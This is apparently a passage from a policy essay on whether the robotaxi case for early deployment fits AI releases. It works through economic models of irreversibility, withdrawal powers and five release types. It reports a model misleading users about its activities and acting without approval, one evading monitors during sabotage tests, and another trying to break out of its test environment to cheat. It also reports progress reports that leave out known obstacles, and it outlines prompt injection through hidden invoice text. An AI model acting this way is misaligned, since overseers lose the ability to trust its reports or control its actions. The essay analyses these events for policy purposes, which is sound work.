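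The same permanence protects legitimate users. A hospital in Kenya that relied on Fable 5 would have lost it on 12 June because of a dispute in Washington, whereas a hospital with its own copy of an open-weight model could have kept using it. This advantage grows as people build more around AI, but a developer can't give it to hospitals without also giving it to fraudsters, who can download the same file.

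Some kinds of harm from an open-weight release are not permanent. If a model helps attackers find a certain kind of software flaw, defenders can repair those flaws, which makes copies of the model less dangerous. But repairs take time, and attackers can start looking for flaws the day the weights are published.

### Waiting for knowledge or learning by use

A release that nobody can undo seems to call for more caution. How much more depends on how people discover harm, which economists have modelled in two opposing ways.

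In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, knowledge arrives with time. Each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a more productive new one, which may or may not turn out to be disastrous. Every year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. If one does come, some sectors that have switched can't switch back. In simplified form, a sector should adopt the new technology when

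yearly gain > µ × λ × η × L

Here µ is the current probability that a disaster is on its way, λ is the yearly rate at which it would strike, η is the chance that the sector would be unable to switch back, and L is the total loss if it couldn't. If µ is 20 per cent, λ is 10 per cent and η is 50 per cent, their product is 1 per cent, so the sector should wait if L is more than 100 times the yearly gain. After ten years without a disaster, µ has fallen to about 8 per cent, and the sector should wait only if L is more than about 240 times the yearly gain.

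Sectors where a disaster would do little damage therefore adopt the technology first, and adoption speeds up once people are fairly confident. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a technology that improves faster should usually spread more slowly. One reason is that they assume a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster. Another is that a high growth rate makes the distant future so valuable that relatively little is lost by a short delay.

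If every sector could always switch back, η would be zero, and the model would give no reason to wait for a technology that was already more productive. The argument for gradual adoption therefore depends on irreversibility. It also assumes that people learn at the same rate however little they use the technology, which Acemoglu and Lensman say they assumed mostly for simplicity.

Gans changes that assumption. In his two-period model, people can discover harm only by using AI, and more use makes discovery more likely. Full use of AI brings a benefit b in each period but, with probability µ, also does damage d. A planner decides how much AI to use in the first period and may change the amount in the second after seeing what happened. The discount factor δ is how much the second period counts compared with the first.

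In an example with b = 1, d = 5 and δ = 0.9, AI would be worth b − µd in each period if nobody could learn anything. Using it would then be worthwhile as long as µ was below b/d, or 20 per cent.

Now suppose that the planner can learn and can reverse the decision. Full use in the first period is certain to reveal any harm. If AI is harmful, the planner stops using it and the second period is worth nothing. If it is harmless, the second period is worth b. Full use is therefore worth

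b − µd + δ(1 − µ)b

The expected value of full use is positive when µ, the chance of harm, is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), which is 1.9/5.9, or about 32 per cent. At a 30 per cent chance of harm, the planner expects to lose 0.5 in the first period and gain 0.63 in the second. The January 2024 draft of Gans's paper prints this limit with d − δb in the denominator, which would raise it to 46 per cent. That does not follow from the draft's own equation, which gives full use an expected value of −0.46 at a 40 per cent chance of harm.

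If the planner can't reverse the decision, the second period must have at least as much AI as the first. Let x be the amount of AI in the first period, from 0 for none to 1 for full use. In Gans's model, x is also the chance that harm comes to light if AI is harmful. If no harm appears, the planner moves to full use, and the total expected value is

(x + δ)(b − µd) + δµx(1 − x)(d − b)

The part before the middle plus sign is what AI would be worth if nobody learned anything, and the rest is the value of learning. Harm comes to light with probability µx, and the planner can then protect the remaining 1 − x of the economy, saving d − b on each unit. Learning is worth nothing if x is 0, because nobody discovers the harm, or if x is 1, because none of the economy is left to protect.

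To find the best x, take the rate at which the value changes as x rises:

b − µd + δµ(1 − 2x)(d − b)

Full use is best only if this is still not negative when x reaches 1. That requires µ to be at most b/((1 + δ)d − δb), which is 1/8.6, or about 12 per cent. Above that, a partial release is better, until at about 23 per cent no release is worthwhile. (The draft's formula puts this last limit at 27 per cent, but its equation for the expected value is already negative there.)

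| Chance that AI is harmful | Best first-period use if nobody can learn | If people learn by use and can reverse | If people learn by use and can't reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | Full | Full | Full |
| 15 per cent | Full | Full | 73 per cent |
| 22 per cent | None | Full | 44 per cent |
| 30 per cent | None | Full | None |
| 40 per cent | None | None | None |

Irreversibility does not always favour waiting. In the 22 per cent row, a planner who couldn't learn would avoid AI altogether, but one who can learn should try it in part of the economy, even if it can't be withdrawn later. In the 15 per cent row, the chance to learn makes an optimistic planner more careful.

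### Learning from less than a full release

Gans contrasts this with "lab learning", in which researchers might find the harm before anyone adopts the technology. On the same figures, with a 30 per cent chance of harm, full reversible use is worth 0.13. Waiting one period while a laboratory investigates is worth more if the laboratory has more than about a 54 per cent chance of finding any harm.

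He notes that laboratory work could be the cheapest way to learn but may miss effects that depend on how people change their behaviour. For instance, students might lose motivation once chatbots make it harder to assess their work, and a laboratory test of the chatbot would be unlikely to reveal that loss.

A small trial with real users avoids much of that problem, and Gans probably undervalues it in his model. He assumes that using AI at 1 per cent of full scale gives only a 1 per cent chance of discovering harm. But trying the system on a tiny fraction of a service's billion weekly users could expose a common fault. If a trial at 1 per cent of full scale were certain to reveal the harm, and the chance of harm were 30 per cent, running the trial and expanding only if it went well would be worth about 0.63, nearly five times as much as releasing to everyone at once.

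For rare disasters, his model errs in the other direction and is too optimistic. It assumes that full use always reveals harm within one period, whereas a catastrophe with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year would probably not happen for decades. It also assumes that stopping AI ends the damage and that people survive to benefit in the second period, which extinction would rule out.

Preparation can also make a release safer. If defenders could reduce the damage from 5 to 3, for example by repairing software before attackers got the model, full reversible use would be worthwhile up to a 49 per cent chance of harm. But Gans points out that there is less to gain from discovering smaller damage early, so better defences weaken the case for releasing a model in order to learn.

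### Which assumptions fit

| Assumption | Company-run robotaxis | Hosted AI model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use brings harm to light | Mostly, because crashes are visible | Partly, because the developer sees conversations but often not their results | Poorly, because the developer sees neither |
| Somebody can end all use | Yes, within hours or days | Yes, within hours, apart from stolen or distilled copies | No |
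| Ending use ends the damage | Yes, apart from injuries already done | Often, but not if users have spread what they learned | Nobody can end use |

Robotaxis fit Gans's reversible case well. Automated vehicles that people buy and come to need for their commute are closer to the sectors in Acemoglu and Lensman's model that can't switch back.

A hosted model also fits the reversible case when its faults are common and people notice them. It fits badly when the harm is hidden, and less well with every year that people organise their work around it. Someone could cut off Fable 5 after three days with little disruption. Cutting off a model that had run a hospital's appointments for five years would be much more disruptive, even though it could be done just as quickly.

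Open-weight release is the hardest kind to defend on either model. Gans's partial release without reversal assumes that the planner can hold AI use at, say, 44 per cent until the results are in. Nobody can limit the use of an open-weight model this way, because anyone can copy it freely. The developer can only choose whether to publish. And since nobody can withdraw the model in response to what they learn, the chance to learn adds nothing to the value of publishing.

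The order of release matters because a developer cannot withdraw weights once it has published them. With a 15 per cent chance of harm and the same figures as before, publishing the weights at once is worth 0.48. Running the model as a service for one period, and publishing the weights only if no harm appears, is worth 1.02. This comparison assumes that both forms are equally useful, which supporters of open weights would dispute because open weights give users privacy and independence. But on these figures, open weights would have to be almost 50 per cent more beneficial than the hosted service to justify publishing them at once.

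### Who can order a withdrawal

California's DMV can stop a driverless-car company by suspending its permit, and it can do so immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk to the public. When the DMV suspended Cruise, the company had the right to demand a hearing, but asking for one would not have delayed the suspension, and police could impound any car that kept operating. The state's utilities commission has overlapping powers over these vehicles, according to *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (San Francisco City Attorney, 2023). The federal road-safety agency can also order a recall of vehicles with a safety defect.

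Developers of AI models need no such permit in the United States, so the government had none to suspend when it became worried about Fable 5. That probably helps explain why it turned to export law. Export rules were designed for sending an identifiable item from one party to another, and Hoefer asks whether Anthropic was exporting the weights, each answer or the capability itself. According to S&P Global (2026), a Commerce Department official told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

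The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. This objection is strong for software that people have already downloaded, but weaker for Fable 5, because the computers that run a hosted model are a chokepoint, and the order took effect within seven hours.

Lutnick's letter was faster but much less open than the DMV's order against Cruise. The DMV published its findings of fact, cited the rule behind each one and told Cruise how to get its permits back. Anthropic says the letter it received gave no specific details of the government's concern.

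Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict it, recall it or withdraw it from the market. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, which is fairer but could be slower. The power is most useful against a hosted model. A provider that had published its weights could stop distributing them in Europe, but a fine would not recover copies already downloaded.

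The accord that six American technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 covers internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee. These might help a company notice that it should withdraw a model, but the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so it gives nobody the power to force a withdrawal.

Anthropic has said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. OpenAI complied when the administration asked it to limit GPT-5.6, but it was more wary of such oversight and cautioned that it "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

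Any such power also needs a standard for using it. Hoefer describes a choice between acting only when a model adds to what people can already do (the marginal risk test) and acting whenever a model has a sensitive capability. The marginal risk test avoids pointless recalls, but it requires officials to know what every other model can do. The broader test is easier to apply but could cover almost every frontier model. It seems sensible for the amount of proof officials need to depend on whether the release can be reversed. They can wait for good evidence of added risk from a hosted model, because they can still act on it after release, but they have to settle the question before a model's weights are made public.

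### Why a developer may not want to

In most cases nobody orders a withdrawal, and the developer has to decide. Acemoglu and Lensman's model predicts that companies will often adopt a harmful technology too fast, because they bear only part of the damage. The same reasoning applies to withdrawing it. Suppose a product has a benefit of 1 and does damage of 5, and the company receives the whole benefit but bears only a fifth of the damage. The company would break even while knowing for certain that the product did more harm than good. If it bore any less of the damage, it would make money by keeping the product in use.

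Competition makes this worse because customers may not come back. While Cruise was off the road, Waymo opened its service to anyone in an 80-square-mile area of Los Angeles and announced plans for more cities. When Fable 5 went offline, critics argued that the shutdown gave Chinese open-source developers time to catch up. Anthropic had also filed for a stock-market listing 11 days earlier. It therefore had strong commercial reasons to believe that the bypass was minor, though that doesn't mean it was wrong.

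Competition also gives each developer a good excuse for not withdrawing a model. If a rival's model can do the same dangerous thing, withdrawing one's own achieves little, as Anthropic argued about Fable 5. Every developer could truthfully make that argument at once, and the capability would stay available because none wanted to be the first to remove it.

Fear of an order can also discourage honesty, because some companies will be tempted to hide a fault if admitting it may close them. Cruise did not tell the DMV about the most damaging seconds of its crash. A regulator therefore has to make concealment worse for a company than disclosure. California partly did this by making Cruise's omission itself a ground for suspension.

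Some companies do stop voluntarily, as Waymo did when it also ended freeway rides outside California. But Waymo had a long lead over its American rivals and could keep carrying passengers on city streets. OpenAI's pause in September is a better example of restraint under close competition, because OpenAI said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. However, it paused only after serious incidents.

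A rule that bound every developer would remove much of the disadvantage of being the first to withdraw a model. Anthropic asked for such rules after the Fable 5 episode, and it would presumably benefit from them the next time it had to withdraw a model. They would work best among companies that answer to the same government and host their own models. An American regulator could not make Moonshot stop publishing weights in China, and an American company that had just withdrawn a similar model would lose its customers to Moonshot's, which nobody can recall once the weights are published.

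## Applying the comparison to five kinds of AI release

The same model can reach people as a warning on a doctor's screen, a chatbot, an agent with a web browser, or a file to download. The argument for releasing automated vehicles early fits some of these much better than others. It assumes that today's harm is large and known, that the new system already does better, that its failures are ordinary, that use improves it, that someone can stop it, and that early failures won't cause a ruinous backlash. Nobody can say much about backlash for any kind of AI release, so we have to judge the fit by the other five premises.

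### A clinic, a chatbot and an agent

A tool that advises clinicians in one health service is the most similar to a robotaxi. Clinicians already make mistakes that reviewers can count, and at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, clinicians with the AI tool made fewer. A bad piece of advice normally affects one patient, and the clinician can reject it. An update might stop the tool from warning about a dangerous pair of drugs in every clinic at once, but this would only return clinicians to working without that warning, as they did before, unless they had stopped checking for themselves. The service can switch the tool off the same day and can learn from the records. The premises of the case for early deployment mostly hold, but nobody has yet shown that patients end up healthier.

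That justifies introducing the tool across the service one clinic at a time while somebody measures patients' health. The service should rely on its own measurements rather than the developer's test scores. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI corrected the scores of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs, according to the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Anyone who chose the model because of those scores had relied on incorrect results for up to 19 days.

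With a public chatbot, the first two premises fail because nobody knows what most users would otherwise have done. OpenAI publishes many test results, but they don't show this. Its main safety tests for GPT-6 Astra use difficult conversations chosen because earlier models handled them badly, and OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

These tests can still compare a new model with an old one, and GPT-6 Astra did at least as well on them as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The old version is a proper baseline for an update because people would otherwise keep using it. This comparison doesn't help anyone decide whether to have the chatbot at all, or whether to give it an ability the old version lacked. The developer can learn about common faults quickly and withdraw a bad version. The driving argument therefore justifies releasing a chatbot gradually, as long as the previous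 version is ready to restore and the model has no very dangerous abilities.

An agent can send the email that a chatbot would only draft. Its failures can affect people who never used it, as Hugging Face discovered, and stopping the agent doesn't reverse a payment it has already made. If the agent does a narrow job, there is a decent baseline for judging it, such as the number of mistakes a human bookkeeper makes over a thousand invoices. But an agent might also obey instructions that a fraudster has printed in tiny white letters on an invoice, an attack called prompt injection that wouldn't work on a bookkeeper.

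In OpenAI's tests, agents' resistance to instructions planted in outside material rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent, so the share of attacks that succeeded fell from about one in 27 to one in 480. But an attacker can keep trying. If each of 1,000 attempts had an independent one in 480 chance of success, at least one would succeed 88 per cent of the time. A good average record is therefore a weak reason to give an agent broad permissions. The argument for deploying automated vehicles early justifies releasing an agent that does a defined job, reaches only the accounts and websites the job needs, and asks before doing anything that is hard to undo.

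### Open weights

Two of the premises fail when a developer publishes a model's weights. Nobody can shut down the copies, which is why Gans's thresholds permit learning by release in so few cases, and the developer sees too little of how the copies are used to improve the model. The baseline can be clearer than a chatbot's, because the developer can compare its model with the open-weight models people already have.

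Before publishing a model's weights, the developer has to test the model without its safeguards, because users can remove them. OpenAI already does some testing of this kind, and ran several biology tests on a "helpful-only" version of GPT-6 Astra, which lacks the usual refusals. Refusals, filters and monitoring count towards the safety of a model that the developer hosts, but a developer that publishes the weights can count only what the model is unable to do. The argument for deploying automated vehicles early supports publishing the weights when the worst harm anyone could do with the model, without its safeguards, is limited, and preferably after the developer has hosted it for a while.

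### GPT-6 Astra at the highest risk level

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out the "Critical" level for Astra, which it had not yet released. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. Critical is the higher of the two cybersecurity levels in OpenAI's framework. A model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

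OpenAI's evidence for the rating was fairly concrete. It tested the model on 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, all disclosed too recently to be in the model's training data. During the test the model also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In another test it built an attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI put less trust in the model's perfect score on an older public benchmark. In one of those tasks the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different one it recalled.

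According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company began the release on 3 September with a limited set of organisations and planned to reach paying ChatGPT users and developers within days. OpenAI released the model to the public for ordinary work, after training it to refuse harmful cyber requests and adding classifiers that look for misuse and a monitor that can stop an agent. It limited advanced security work to a small group of testers and planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders.

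The company gave two main reasons for thinking this was safe enough. The first was that the model had become harder to misuse. It refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The second was that it had become less likely to attack anything on its own initiative. OpenAI set both models extremely hard hacking tasks in which they could cheat by breaking into the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. (The launch page gives 48 per cent for what seems to be the same test.)

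Both results are less reassuring than they look. About one jailbreak request in 12 still got past the model's own refusals, though the classifiers should stop many of those. A model that never cheated in, say, 300 runs of the cheating test could still cheat up to about 1 per cent of the time. OpenAI acknowledged this on 9 September, when it added to the system card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

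Monitoring is supposed to catch what remains, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told it to evade the monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the safeguards may also interrupt honest users' work that is unrelated to security, and a developer's task stops when it is flagged.

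The premises about stopping and learning hold for GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI hosts the model and watches how people use it. The premise about ordinary failures doesn't hold, and OpenAI gave no estimate of whether the model would prevent more attacks than it enabled. The driving argument can justify giving the advanced abilities to vetted defenders, who can repair the flaws they find, but not the wider release, which depends on a separate claim that the safeguards make a dangerous model safe to sell. OpenAI had been strengthening its cyber safeguards since February, but it released the model less than four weeks after first suspecting that it was Critical.

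### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

OpenAI planned to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the BBC that the model occasionally misled users about its activities or acted without approval (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI cancels launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after critical security issues*).

Those are faults in how the model behaved, whereas the Critical rating concerns what a model can do. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra despite its rating partly because it trusted the model to stay within its instructions, and it didn't trust GPT-6.1 Astra enough. A robotaxi company would probably also keep its old software running if an update made its cars merge more smoothly but occasionally drive outside their zone. Passengers would lose only the smoother merging. Delay does little harm when a tolerable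 version is already in service, so OpenAI could be right to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra even if it didn't believe the model was very dangerous.

OpenAI never released that model. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, shortly after it resumed training its most capable models with their internet access cut off, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It released a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, at the same time.

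Part of OpenAI's complaint about GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved, was how the model reported on its work to users. GPT-6.2 Astra may still have this problem. In extracts quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI concedes that both new models' reports leave out known obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra's did. Since the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, it doesn't show whether the new models' reports are better or worse than GPT-6.1 Astra's.

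The new models were also easier to jailbreak in early tests. After OpenAI adjusted their refusals, the models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Yet in an internal test on recent browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran arbitrary code in 53.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

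By then a Critical rating had become almost routine. In October OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Terra, also rated Critical, to subscribers and developers for a dollar per million input tokens (a token is a chunk of text). Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own example of its use was copying details from invoices into accounting software.

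PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* criticizes OpenAI for limiting its best cyber model to vetted teams and then, two weeks later, selling comparable capabilities openly. The criticism is partly unfair, because the public models should refuse much of what GPT-6 Cyber does for approved customers. But this means that refusals and the filters around them separate the public from a Critical capability, and the refusals had just needed repair.

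### The five releases side by side

| Release | Baseline | Evidence | Size of harm | Reversibility | What the driving argument justifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool for clinicians in one health service | Clinicians without the tool | Good on errors, thin on patients' health | Mostly one patient at a time | The service can switch it off and carry on | Use across the service, clinic by clinic |
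| Public chatbot | Unknown for most uses; the old version, for an update | Good on common faults, poor on rare ones | Usually small per user, but millions share the same fault | Quick to withdraw, though people may already have acted on its advice | Gradual release, if the model has no very dangerous abilities |
| Agent with tools and internet access | A person doing the same job, if the job is narrow | Poor against attackers, who adapt | Can reach people who never used it | The developer can stop it but can't always undo its actions | Defined jobs with limited permissions |
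| Open-weight model | Open-weight models people already have | Mostly tests from before publication | Whatever the model can do without safeguards | Nobody can recall the copies | Publication only if the bare model's worst harm is limited |
| Model at its developer's highest cyber-risk level | What attackers and defenders can do without it | Mostly the developer's own tests | Possibly very large | The developer can end access but not the effects of an attack | Advanced abilities for vetted defenders only |

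One model can belong in several rows. GPT-6 Astra, for example, is a chatbot for some customers and an agent for others, and it has a Critical rating in both cases. It makes sense to apply the strictest row that fits, unless the developer can restrict the model enough that the row no longer describes it.

### Restricted access and a car's operating area

Waymo's operating area keeps its cars on roads for which the company has evidence. A developer can try to do something similar by restricting who uses a model, what it will do for them, or what it can access. OpenAI does all three. It approves trusted customers for GPT-6.2 only for a particular field and use, and it trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that researchers set, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

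Restricting who can use a model works well against misuse. Suppose one person in 100,000 would use it to attack somebody. A service with 100 million users would have about 1,000 attackers, while a programme with 5,000 users would probably have none, even if the vetting didn't work. But an honest customer's agent can still do something nobody asked for, and to prevent that the developer has to limit what the agent can access.

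OpenAI's Daybreak Red Team, a service in which agents look for weaknesses in a customer's software, has a limit similar to Waymo's boundary. The agents work in isolated environments, and a review system controls which applications and network endpoints they can reach, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026). Neither limit depends on guessing anyone's intentions, whereas a refusal often does, because a request to find the weak point in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or from a thief.

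A digital boundary is still weaker than a geographic one, because some of the skills that make it necessary could also defeat it. Better driving does not help a robotaxi get around a rule that confines it to Los Angeles, but a model that improves at hacking also becomes more able to break out of whatever encloses it.

Critics of the comparison also reasonably object that a model bought to read invoices still has its hacking skills, whereas a taxi that Waymo sends to Torrance can only drive. Ziosi and colleagues say developers must look beyond a model's intended uses because its capabilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. A malicious invoice could, in principle, trigger an ability that the customer never wanted.

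A defender of restricted release can reply that an ability matters only if the model has a way to use it. If the invoice reader has no internet connection and can only fill in five boxes, it can't attack a bank, whatever its abilities. Monitoring is easier too, since any output other than five filled boxes is suspicious. This seems right as long as the limits stay in place, but customers will want to loosen them. An invoice reader is more useful if it can email suppliers about missing details, but then it can also email the company's bank records to a stranger.

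Distillation can also transfer abilities despite these limits. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that even innocent answers about coding and defence may pass on skills that help attackers, without passing on the safeguards. A model's private reasoning is especially useful for distillation. In an internal test, OpenAI's updated protections cut the success rate of attempts to extract this reasoning from 54 per cent with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra. Customers still see the final answers, so the protections reduce the problem but do not end it.

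Restrictions keep out some people who would do good. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports complaints from security researchers that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without guardrails. Limited access has still produced useful work. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, used OpenAI's models to identify four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and that Poland's computer emergency team found six in the operating system of MikroTik's routers. Developers have published fixes in both cases. These examples come from OpenAI itself and can't show what a wider programme would have found, but they suggest that defenders can benefit without a public release.

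### A medical model that might cause a catastrophe

Suppose releasing a medical model to everyone would save 50,000 lives a year but add the risk from the earlier example, a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 100 million people. The expected loss of 100,000 lives a year outweighs the benefit. If the added chance were 1 in 10,000, a full release would save a net 40,000 lives a year on average.

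The table gives two answers here, because the model belongs both with the clinicians' tool and with the most dangerous models. The developer's best hope is a restricted version that keeps most of the benefit and little of the risk. Let B be the lives a full release would save each year, p the yearly chance of catastrophe it would add, and L the number of deaths in the catastrophe. If the restricted version keeps a share k of the benefit and a share f of the risk, it does more good than harm when

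kB > f × p × L

Suppose first that the benefit comes from spotting tuberculosis on X-rays and the danger from the model's ability to design viruses. A hospital service that accepts only X-rays and returns only a diagnosis might keep 90 per cent of the benefit and 1 per cent of the risk. If p is 1 in 1,000, the service saves 45,000 lives a year against an expected loss of 1,000. It would be worth releasing at any p below 4.5 per cent.

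Now suppose the benefit comes from designing gene therapies. Doctors deliver many of these inside the shells of harmless viruses, and skill at redesigning the shells might also help someone make a harmful virus. OpenAI tests this kind of skill by asking its models to predict which altered shells of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, will package properly. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.528, below the 0.6 the company provisionally treats as a warning sign.

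The developer could limit such a model to approved laboratories, which would keep amateurs out. But if most of the danger came from trained people inside those laboratories, the restriction might leave 80 per cent of the risk and 90 per cent of the benefit. With p at 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would be 80,000 lives a year, against 45,000 saved. The release would be worthwhile only if p were below about 1 in 1,800.

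Choosing the users carefully would help even less if the model caused the catastrophe by acting on its own. The developer could protect the public from misuse by keeping the model inside the company and releasing only the medicines it designed. But running the model would still be risky unless the company could also contain the model.

Separating the X-ray service from the full release matters even when the full release would do more good than harm. At 1 in 10,000, the full release would save a net 40,000 lives a year, but the X-ray service alone would save a net 44,900. A regulator who asked only whether a release was better than none could approve the full release, the worse of the two.

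Outsiders can test whether the uses are separate, although nobody can measure p by watching the model. OpenAI says that SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra both without refusals and with safeguards. Testers could do the same with the medical model, first seeing what virus designs they could get from the bare version and then trying to get the same designs from the X-ray service. A single success would be a good reason to stop treating the two uses as separate, but even months of failure wouldn't prove that the service keeps only 1 per cent of the risk.
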